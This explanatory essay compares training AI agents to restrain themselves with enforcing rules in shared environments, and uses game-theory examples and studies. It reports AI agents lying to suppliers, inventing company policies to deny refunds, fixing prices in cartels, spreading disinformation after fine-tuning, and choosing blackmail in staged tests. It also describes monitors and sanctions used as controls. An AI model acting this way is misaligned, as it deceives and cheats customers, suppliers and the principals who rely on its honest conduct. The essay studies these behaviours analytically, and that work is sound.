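# Rules for the environment or alignment of each agent: how to prevent harmful behaviour when AI agents compete

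## What are the two approaches, and what harm are they meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans, uses software tools and acts with little human supervision. Companies and individuals use agents in settings shared with other agents, such as markets, booking systems and pools of computing power. An agent competing there for money, users or a limited resource can often do better for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, by making others worse off. There are two broad remedies. Developers can change the agents so that they avoid harming others even when the rules allow it. Alternatively, whoever runs the shared setting can change its rules so that even an agent indifferent to others avoids harming them. Researchers and companies disagree about how far each remedy can be relied on.

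### Extraction, restraint and rules

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, opens with a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour before dawn. A radio warning orders them back because there are whales in the area. Ninety turn round, some because their captains cannot bear to hurt the animals and others because their captains fear a fine. The other ten carry on, and only they come home with a catch.

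The ten captains are an everyday example of extractive behaviour, in which an agent gains by taking more from others or from a shared resource than it adds. Among AI agents, the clearest example so far is pricing. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found the same with agents built on language models, and small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. Buyers pay more as a result, and no one need have planned this, since each agent did the job its owner gave it.

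Agent-level alignment means making an agent restrain itself, through training, built-in values or instructions that nothing outside the agent enforces. The captain who turns back out of pity for the whales has this kind of restraint. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, describes an AI example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, though only its own disposition prevents it from doing so. It should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay.

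The word "alignment" usually covers more than this. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and, more broadly, of the people the systems affect. When agents compete, the part that matters is restraint toward everyone else, because an agent might carry out its owner's wishes perfectly by emptying the fishery.

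An environment-level rule is a limit, price, penalty or condition of access that takes effect whatever the agent values. The fine that the other captains fear is one example. For an AI agent, another would be a payment account that declines every charge above a set sum. The frightened captains and the compassionate ones did the same thing that morning, so their conduct alone does not show which remedy is at work. To find out, one would have to abolish the fine and see which captains sail.

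Instructions in a prompt often look like environment-level rules, but they belong with agent-level alignment because they hold only as long as the model complies. Clubic describes another example from the Model Spec, in which the model has a budget of $4,000 and twenty-four hours to book a business trip to London. It must never exceed those limits, even where doing so would serve the user. If the user's bank refuses charges beyond $4,000, the cap becomes an environment-level rule and binds a badly trained model as firmly as a good one. A fine announced in a prompt is also only an instruction if nobody will ever collect it. Quotas, fines that are collected, and blocked actions are environment-level rules because they work even on an agent that doesn't care about them.

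Pierucci and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using a tool from political science. Crawford and Ostrom's "institutional grammar" breaks a regulation into parts: who is governed, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action is, under what conditions, and what follows if they disobey. For example, "agents must not draw more than ten units a day, or else they lose access for a week" is a rule because it includes a penalty. If the penalty is removed, it becomes a norm, and compliance depends on whether the agent has internalised it. If the "must not" is removed too, the sentence only describes what agents do, which the grammar calls a strategy. On this account, training and prompting produce norms. As evidence that norms can fail, Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were breaking policy.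 Those simulations were staged insider-threat scenarios, so they show that an instruction can fail under pressure, but not how often it would fail in ordinary work.

### Four agents and one resource

A small example makes the harm measurable. Suppose four agents share one resource, such as a fishing ground or a pool of computing power. Agent i takes x_i units, and the four together take X. Each unit is worth 80 − X to the agent that takes it, because heavier use makes fish scarcer or the queue for computing power longer. Agent i's payoff is therefore x_i(80 − X).

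A self-interested agent takes the amount that maximizes its own payoff. Agent i's payoff is x_i(80 − R − x_i), where R is the total the other three take. This rises with x_i until 80 − R − 2x_i reaches zero, so the agent's best choice is x_i = (80 − R)/2. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, so all four must be making their best choice at once. Since the agents are identical, each takes the same amount x, and R = 3x. Then x = (80 − 3x)/2, which gives 5x = 80, so each agent takes 16.

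The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the largest total payoff to everyone counted. The four payoffs add up to X(80 − X), which is largest when X = 40, or 10 units each if shared equally.

| | Each takes | Total taken | Value of a unit | Payoff each | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 16 | 64 | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Social optimum | 10 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 1,600 |

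Every agent would be better off at the optimum, but each has an incentive to take more. If the other three take 10 each, the fourth does best by taking 25. Its payoff rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225, while each of the others drops from 400 to 250, a combined loss of 450.

The gap between 1,024 and 1,600 comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. Each extra unit an agent takes lowers the value of every unit by 1. The agent counts this loss on its own x_i units but ignores it on the X − x_i units the others hold. An extra unit therefore adds 80 − X − x_i to the agent's own payoff but 80 − 2X to the group's total. The difference, X − x_i, is the loss the others bear, which is 48 at the equilibrium. If one agent cut back from 16 units to 15, its own payoff would fall from 256 to 255, and the payoff of each of the other three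 would rise from 256 to 272. A self-interested agent has no reason to give up 1 so that the others can gain 48.

Either approach can close this gap in theory. An agent that gave the others' payoffs the same weight as its own would choose 10, and so would an agent indifferent to the others' payoffs if it faced a cap of 10 or a suitable charge per unit.

The phrase "everyone counted" in the definition is somewhat suspect, however. Economists use the same formula for a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. There, 80 − X is the price customers pay, and cutting sales from 16 units each to 10 raises it from 16 to 40. The sellers' optimum is therefore a cartel. The same restraint that protects a fishery is price-fixing in a market, and it counts as harmful only if the total includes the buyers as well as the agents. Pierucci and colleagues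 formally define the optimum as the largest total payoff to the players, although a companion paper applies their framework to a Cournot market in which collusion against consumers is the harm to prevent.

### Where the distinction comes from

Bariach and Law trace the preference for rules over better characters to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) proposed to end strife by having people surrender some of their freedom to a sovereign, without first trying to improve them. The modern vocabulary owes more to the economist Douglass North. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) reports his 1990 definition of institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another, including laws, property rights, conventions and customs, along with whatever enforces them. Chai adds a point that most of today's advocates would accept, which is that a property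 right leaves people as greedy as before but makes theft less worthwhile than trade.

North's definition is wider than the debate about AI agents needs, since it includes customs, which may exist partly in the minds of those who follow them. For AI agents, the useful sense of "institution" is a set of rules together with the monitoring and consequences that back them. Chai's proposal shows how hard the word can be to pin down. It would organise the components inside a single AI system so that they compete for resources and each component loses out if it misbehaves. Although institutions inspired the proposal, it is a way of building an agent and would not apply to other agents in the same market.

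Computer scientists came to the question from robotics. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) used mobile robots to study restrictions that designers fix in advance so that many programs, written by many programmers, can coexist. As in traffic law, if every robot keeps to the right, no two of them have to negotiate when they meet. The early theory assumed that agents would obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow, and that the theory had neglected whether a law would be stable among them. "Take 10" in the four-agent example is an excellent social law with this defect, because each designer can gain 225 by building an agent that breaks it. A law that relies on every designer to write it into the agent is still agent-level alignment by the test given above.

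Later researchers in normative multi-agent systems, the study of software agents under explicit norms, distinguish two environment-level methods, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible, as a turnstile does for passengers without a ticket. Enforcement leaves the action possible but attaches a consequence, as a ticket inspector does. Regimentation requires control of every way to take the action and a full description, in advance, of what to forbid. Enforcement can deal with cases afterwards, but somebody must notice the breach, judge the evidence and impose a penalty large enough to matter. Pierucci and colleagues call these three requirements monitoring, adjudication and enforcement. They also describe AMELI, software from this tradition that mediates interactions between agents and applies sanctions for violations.

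### The positions in 2026

Pierucci and colleagues take the most ambitious version of the institutional position. They argue that capable models can acquire goals their developers did not intend and may treat safety training as optional when it obstructs those goals. They also argue that agents that look aligned individually can drift into collusion when they interact. In their view, better training will not guarantee good conduct in the face of these risks, so researchers should ask "which environments make compliant policies the best response across contexts". They propose a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have (active, warned, fined, suspended) and the conduct that moves it between them. A monitor compares the agents' logged actions and messages with a published list of prohibitions, and a controller imposes the sanctions. Some standings also make certain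 actions unavailable to the agent, so the design combines enforcement with regimentation.

The formal argument for it subtracts a sanction S from the payoff of any agent that departs from the social optimum. If S is larger than the most any agent could gain by departing, no agent benefits from departing, and the optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the four-agent example, any sanction above 225 would be enough. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that compliance then becomes rational "regardless of internal dispositions". The algebra is right, but it assumes that every departure is detected and sanctioned, and that the sanction is in fact a loss for the agent.

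Huang, Truong and colleagues (2026) take a more guarded view in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They regard the tools, finite resources and decision authority that agents share as "artificial commons", which can fail in the same ways as a common pasture. Their poster lists open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as examples. Because a model that behaves well alone may still do harm in a group, they want researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under. They expressly deny that agent societies need more punishment. Sanctions can set off cascades of retaliation, and enforcement has drawbacks of its own, so they ask what makes a sanction intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

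Bariach and Law want as serious an investment in the conditions under which agents meet as in the agents themselves. They write that training safe agents remains essential and is still an unsolved problem, even for a single family of models. But they argue that no shared environment will ever contain only aligned agents, and that agents do not yet have the reputations and laws that give people reason to restrain themselves.

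The other approach, taken by some developers, is to train models on published principles. Anthropic has a written "constitution" for its models, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's Model Spec to it. Despite its name, such a constitution is agent-level, because it works through the model's training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these bear directly on competition. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.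 A model that fully internalised both would have some reason to take fewer than 16 units. It is hard to say how many fewer, because the whole scheme is founded on faithfulness to the intent of the person the model works for, and that person may well prefer 25.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, not a complete defence. It says its models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes produces the right answers for unintended reasons, so that models misbehave in new situations. No user or developer may override the Spec's "hard rules", but even these still depend on the model to apply them. OpenAI also notes that the Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also has monitoring and policy enforcement.

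The institutional camp still uses training and the developers still use monitoring, so they disagree mainly about which to rely on when the other fails. OpenAI argues for values because models taking more consequential actions need judgement in situations that nobody foresaw and their instructions don't cover. Pierucci and colleagues would reply that judgement is exactly what fails under pressure. But their monitor can only check conduct against prohibitions that somebody thought to write down, and they concede that their framework moves the alignment problem from the design of agents to the design of institutions.

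## Why does competition push agents toward extraction?

Competition affects agents through incentives and optimisation. An agent has an incentive to extract when it can see that it would gain by taking more. Optimisation happens when developers train an agent on its record of winning, which makes the behaviour that won more common. This can make an agent extractive even if it never works out what it stands to gain.

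### Incentive

In the four-agent example, an agent whose three rivals take 10 units each can raise its payoff from 400 to 625 by taking 25. The three that still take 10 then earn 250 each, slightly less than the 256 they would earn if no agent showed any restraint. Any one of them can then raise its own payoff to about 306 by taking 17.5 units while the others take 45 in total. Taking more than 10 increases an agent's payoff as long as the other three take fewer than 60 in total.

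More competitors make the problem worse. With n self-interested agents, each takes 80/(n + 1) units in equilibrium. A single agent takes 40 and earns the full 1,600, because it bears all the damage its use causes. Total earnings fall to 1,024 with four agents and to 304 with nineteen, who take 4 units each. Each of the nineteen has such a small share of the resource that almost all the damage it does falls on the others.

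Rewarding agents for rank can also push them to take more than the amount that maximises their own earnings. Suppose only the top earner stays in business, so that the fourth agent cares about its lead over the other three. If the others take 10 units each, its lead is (x − 10)(50 − x), which is largest when it takes 30 units. It then earns 600 instead of 625, but its lead grows because each rival drops from 250 to 200. Some tests of AI agents create this kind of contest. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising part of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated market in which the prompt included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

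*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains how competitive pressure affects people who would prefer to behave well. It assumes that firm owners value ethical conduct but choose less of it as their income falls, as people do with most goods. Suppose a shoemaker employs adults, spends $9 on each pair and sells it for $10. A rival that hires children and spends only $7 a pair can sell at $8. The shoemaker must then hire children, lose money or close, even if neither owner is unusually greedy.

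On this account, competition spreads misconduct when the misconduct saves money. In Shleifer's example, a bribe that reduces a firm's taxes lowers its costs, so competitors have to bribe too, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to report it. But a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to raises its costs, which gives it a reason to complain. Such bribes are still common, which Shleifer attributes partly to officials having to buy their posts and recover the money. Thanassoulis (2023) models which forms of misconduct can persist among a few large firms and which can persist among many small ones.

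An AI agent has no income of its own, so financial pressure falls on its principal. A company with comfortable profits can afford an agent that grants every fair refund, while a company close to bankruptcy may look for a stingier one. Shleifer expects moral persuasion to work on firms such as Nike, whose brand brings in extra profit, and to fail where competitors have no such profit. This is a reason not to rely on each company to choose a restrained agent voluntarily. But he is hardly more hopeful about regulation, which he expects cost-cutting competition to defeat in many cases, especially where the state is weak.

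### Optimisation

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the main experiment on optimisation. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, competed in three simulated arenas. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each arena had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

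El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the losing message. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought. Neither method rewarded lying as such, and the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful and keep to the source.

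El and Zou measured success by pitting each trained model against its untrained version and calculating how far its win rate exceeded 50%. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with their sources and flagged harmful ones. The results for text feedback follow.

| Arena | Model | Wins above 50% (points) | Harm | Messages flagged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
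| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. Posts encouraging harmful behaviour increased too, but remained below 2%. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate while winning more often.

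The paper's abstract makes some of these trade-offs look neater than they were by combining results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. The model that gained 6.3 points showed a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, both come from a single model.

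The automated judge is a serious limitation in the sales arena because so few pitches were misleading. GPT-4o assessed each set of pitches three times. For Llama, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback. The 14% rise therefore comes mostly from one low reading before training. El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on twenty messages for each harm. Its labels matched the human ones in eighteen of the twenty cases, or sixteen for encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the check included only ten honest pitches, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 or 3%, which could account for every flagged pitch. False alarms are a less likely explanation for the results on Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled and the three assessments barely differed.

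The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on), training still produced more wins. Misrepresentation and populism rose by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. With text feedback from this audience, Qwen gained 7.75 points in sales with only a 6% rise in misrepresentation, well within the judge's margin of error. With the original audience, it had gained almost nothing, yet misrepresentation had risen by 40%. More winning did not reliably come with more misleading content, and some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself, not from the reward for winning.

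El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. That is very close to the gain in simulation, so the persuasive skill carries over to humans. But nobody in the test bought the watch case and found out what it was made of, so we can't conclude that people reward deception. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the effect.

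The experiment shows that training a model on success can produce falsehoods no one asked for, even when the model is told to be truthful. The size of the effect in a real market is much less certain. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

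### Vending machines and a queue for computing power

Other researchers have existing models run a business without training them on the results. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports an experiment that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. Twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each ran a simulated vending machine for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks, found suppliers online, negotiated prices and dealt with complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals and could email them. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited cutting legal or ethical corners.

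The agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and agreed on prices with competitors. Soltes considers this deliberate, based on the agents' written reasoning. Each agent also paid a fee for the text it generated, including its reasoning, so even considering a refund cost money. Agents that at first weighed requests carefully came to dismiss most of them, often without reading them properly. This is close to Shleifer's mechanism, because treating customers fairly was an expense and the agents learned to cut it.

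Three of the agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". Competition helped customers here, since price-fixing is a way of avoiding competition and the member that broke the agreement was offering buyers a lower price.

A profit target can be enough to make an agent lie, even without rivals. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a public test in which agents run vending businesses. The prompt tells each agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a run with no other vending operator in the market, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. The report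 counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

The competitive version puts several agents' vending machines at the same location and scores each agent separately. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that it broke truces, fabricated supplier bids and ignored refunds while reaching a then-record score. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. In four games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, all three deceived suppliers but none colluded. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of those games, also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

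It is harder to tell whether misconduct made these agents richer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than earlier versions and earned less. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when working alone, $9,235 against $11,182. But giving up cartels cannot explain that gap, because a solo agent has nobody to collude with. The gap is also smaller than the margin of error of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo score, $15,515, and never lied. A strong negotiator may have less need to cheat. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the option of lying.

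In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave if their earlier training rewarded misbehaviour, and that they then find ways to justify it to themselves. If so, the vending results would be partly a product of training as well as of the incentives in the game. This remains a conjecture, because the games show how the models behave but not how they were trained.

Agents can also extract from one another without deceiving anybody. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time. An agent could pay for a guarantee that moved its jobs up the queue. Some agents did this repeatedly to hold on to the cheap tier, which pushed others into slower or unaffordable service and left some jobs unfinished. Two agents could end up giving each other priority and delaying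 everyone else without any explicit agreement. This is the same externality as in the four-agent example, since an agent buying priority compares the fee with the time it saves and ignores the time others lose.

Here the designers themselves made extraction possible by offering a guarantee for sale, without which agents could not have jumped the queue this way. To see what drove the behaviour, Huang and colleagues varied features such as the fee while keeping the agents' roles, prompts and goals fixed. Across their experiments on competition, warnings to behave fairly or avoid collusion were often not enough when exploitation was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the warnings.

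### Evidence on the other side

Dewatripont and Tirole recall that many eighteenth-century thinkers, including Montesquieu and Hume, took the opposite view, that markets created trust between strangers. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They selected 45 of the 95 designs at random and divided 18,123 participants among them. The pooled results showed that competition harmed moral behaviour, but only slightly. The effect varied a good deal between designs, which is a reason for caution about any single experiment, including those with AI agents.

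The comparison with AI has limits, because nobody retrained the participants on whatever had won the last round. Optimisation could have a large effect on models even if incentives have a small effect on people.

Agents can also benefit from honesty when they expect to meet again. Suppose the four agents play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability p of another. If anyone takes more than 10, all of them take 16 from then on. An agent that takes 25 gains 225 now and loses 400 − 256 = 144 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so restraint is worthwhile if 144p/(1 − p) is at least 225, or p is at least about 0.61. With nineteen agents the threshold rises to 0.84, because each agent's fair share is small compared with what it could take. The same incentive can sustain a cartel, so an agent's reputation among its fellow sellers may be bad for buyers.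 Customers and suppliers also need to be able to remember how an agent has behaved.

Shleifer doubts that reputation works quickly enough, since most shoppers want cheaper shoes and do not ask who made them. He is optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement.

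Reputation matters unusually little in Vending-Bench because only the final balance counts. A refund on the last day costs the agent money and earns it only goodwill it can't use. But the fixed end date cannot explain every case of extraction. Opus 5.5 lied about soda prices on day 6, with almost the whole year left, and got the discount.

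## If every agent were aligned, would the group be safe?

The answer depends on whose interests each agent serves. "Aligned" can mean that an agent faithfully pursues what its own principal wants, or that it gives weight to everyone its actions affect. When principals compete, an agent can be aligned in the first sense but not the second. If the owners of the four agents in the shared-resource example each want as much money as possible, agents that faithfully pursue that goal will take 16 units each. Every owner then receives 256, when each could have received 400.

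### Agents faithful to their own principals

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general theory of this situation. In a delegation game, the agents make the moves and the principals are affected by the results, so each outcome's value to the agents is specified separately from its value to the principals. The theory distinguishes control problems, in which an agent departs from its principal's wishes, from cooperation problems, in which the agents do badly together even though each follows its principal's wishes.

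In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion takes 3 off the value of the motorway or 2 off the value of the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the journeys exactly as their cars do. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. So both take the motorway and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, they would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4.

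Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best response to what the others do. Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the group. Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close.

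Perfect scores on the two individual measures do little to guarantee a good outcome for the group. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 101 and its partner loses 1. Each agent gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two faithful and competent agents both refuse and get 0. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the welfare loss in such a game can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst possible welfare.

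Nearly identical preferences do not solve the problem either. Suppose each of two agents names a whole number from 0 to 100. If the numbers match, both agents receive that amount. If they differ, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both agents want high numbers, so their interests almost coincide. But each can gain by naming a number one below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 0. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of options grows, collective alignment can approach 1 while the principals lose nearly everything.

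Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of four terms. The first grows with the misalignment between agents and their principals, and the second with the agents' mistakes. The third is (1 − collective capability) multiplied by the gap between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. The fourth corrects for agents whose payoffs exaggerate some principals' stakes compared with others'. In the four-agent example, only the third term is nonzero, and the gap is 400 − 256 = 144 for each principal. The principals lose all 144 if their agents have no means of cooperating, and nothing if the agents can make a bargain and keep it.

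The theorem shows that faithful agents are not enough. It doesn't establish whether to add a disposition to the agents or a rule to their environment, because collective capability covers any means of cooperating, including communication, commitments, norms and institutions.

### Agents that care about everyone

Suppose instead that each of the four agents maximises its own payoff plus w times the total payoff of the other three. Taking one more unit adds 80 − X − x_i to the agent's own payoff and reduces the others' total payoff by X − x_i, where X is the total taken by all four. The agent therefore stops when 80 − X − x_i = w(X − x_i). If all four take the same amount x, this becomes 80 − 5x = 3wx, so each takes 80/(5 + 3w).

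| Weight on others' payoffs (w) | Each takes | Total payoff | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,024 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 1,185 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 1,355 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 1,515 | 85% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,600 | 100% |

The best argument for agent-level alignment is that a little goodwill achieves a lot, because the first cuts are the most valuable. At the selfish equilibrium, an agent that gives up a unit loses far less than the others gain, so even a weak concern for them is enough to make it cut back. Agents that count one another's payoffs half as much as their own recover most of the value lost to selfishness, without a monitor or fines.

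But the result depends on who "the others" are. If the four agents are sellers in a market, their goodwill toward one another produces the cartel described earlier. Buyers gain X²/2 from buying X units at a price of 80 − X, so buyers and sellers together gain 80X − X²/2, which is largest when X = 80. (The price is then zero, because the sellers in this example have no costs.) An instruction to "be cooperative" could therefore reduce sales if the agents took it to mean concern for fellow sellers, or increase them if they took it to mean equal concern for everyone.

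Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which agents cooperated at the buyers' expense. Between three and eight agents competed in a market where all of them paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. They cooperated for profit rather than out of any particular affection for one another. By the delegation theory's measures, however, they would score well on collective capability, because they avoided a price war that would have cost their principals money.

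### How goodwill can get stuck

Even agents that weigh everyone's interests equally can settle into a bad outcome. The clearest results come from congestion games, in which agents choose among roads or machines that slow down as more agents use them. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest possible total delay.

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports a theorem by Caragiannis and colleagues for games in which delay rises linearly with the number of users. If every agent gives weight w to the others' delays, the price of anarchy can reach (5 + 4w)/(2 + w). This rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for agents that care about everyone equally, so altruism makes the worst case worse.

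Chen and colleagues give a small example that can be pictured as three agents using six computer servers, three slow and three fast. An agent waits 2 minutes on a slow server, or 1 minute on a fast one, for every agent using that server, including itself. Each agent can do its job the short way, using one slow server and one fast one, or the long way, using two slow servers and one fast one. If all three choose the short way, none of them share a server, and each waits 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three choose the long way, every slow server has two users, and each agent waits 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

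Suppose all the agents are on the long way and one considers switching. It would join a slow server that already has two users and a fast server that has one, so it would wait 6 + 2 = 8 minutes and save 1. The other two agents would wait longer on the servers it joined and less on the servers it left, for a combined loss of 1 minute. An agent that counts everyone equally would stay because the total wait wouldn't improve, but a selfish agent would switch. The second agent could then save 4 minutes by switching, and the third could save 7 after that, which would bring the total wait down to 9 minutes.

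The trap does not depend on the exact tie. If the slow servers took 1.9 minutes per user instead of 2, the first agent to switch would save 0.9 minutes but delay the others by a total of 1 minute. An altruist would then have a positive reason to stay, and the group would still wait almost three times as long as necessary. Each agent is right about the effect of its own move but mistakenly considers one move at a time, when the improvement requires three.

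This result concerns the worst equilibrium, but altruism improves the best one. Chen and colleagues show that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum. At full weight (w = 1) that equals the minimum, so altruistic agents that agreed on the short way would have no reason to leave it. In simpler games, where every agent picks a single server from the same list, altruism improves even the worst equilibrium, from 4/3 times the minimum for selfish agents to the minimum itself for fully altruistic ones, provided that the agents do not choose at random. The four-agent example has no trap either, because fully altruistic agents keep adjusting until they take 40 units in total.

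In theory, then, goodwill does not always help the group. It helps when each agent can improve matters by acting alone, but it may leave the group stuck in a bad outcome when several agents must change together. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that adding some altruistic traffic to selfish traffic can make congestion worse. In POLIS, an experiment with language-model agents, a goal of total welfare also lowered efficiency.

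### What language-model agents have done

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation that was an early test of whether language models could share a resource without exhausting it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each simulation as having five agents, all running on the same model, that must balance their own consumption against the survival of the resource. Most models failed; only the largest and most powerful ever reached a sustainable outcome, and the best survival rate was below 54%. Communication between the agents was important for success.

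Poor foresight would produce the same collapse as greed. One version of the test therefore tells the agents how much each can take before the resource starts to shrink, and asks them to consider what would happen if everyone took more. The models tested are also now very old, so GovSim's scores are weak evidence about agents in use in late 2026.

More foresight does not necessarily produce more restraint. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a public goods game, in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common project. Seven copies of the same model played fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions grew by 60% before being shared equally. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent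 did better by keeping its tokens.

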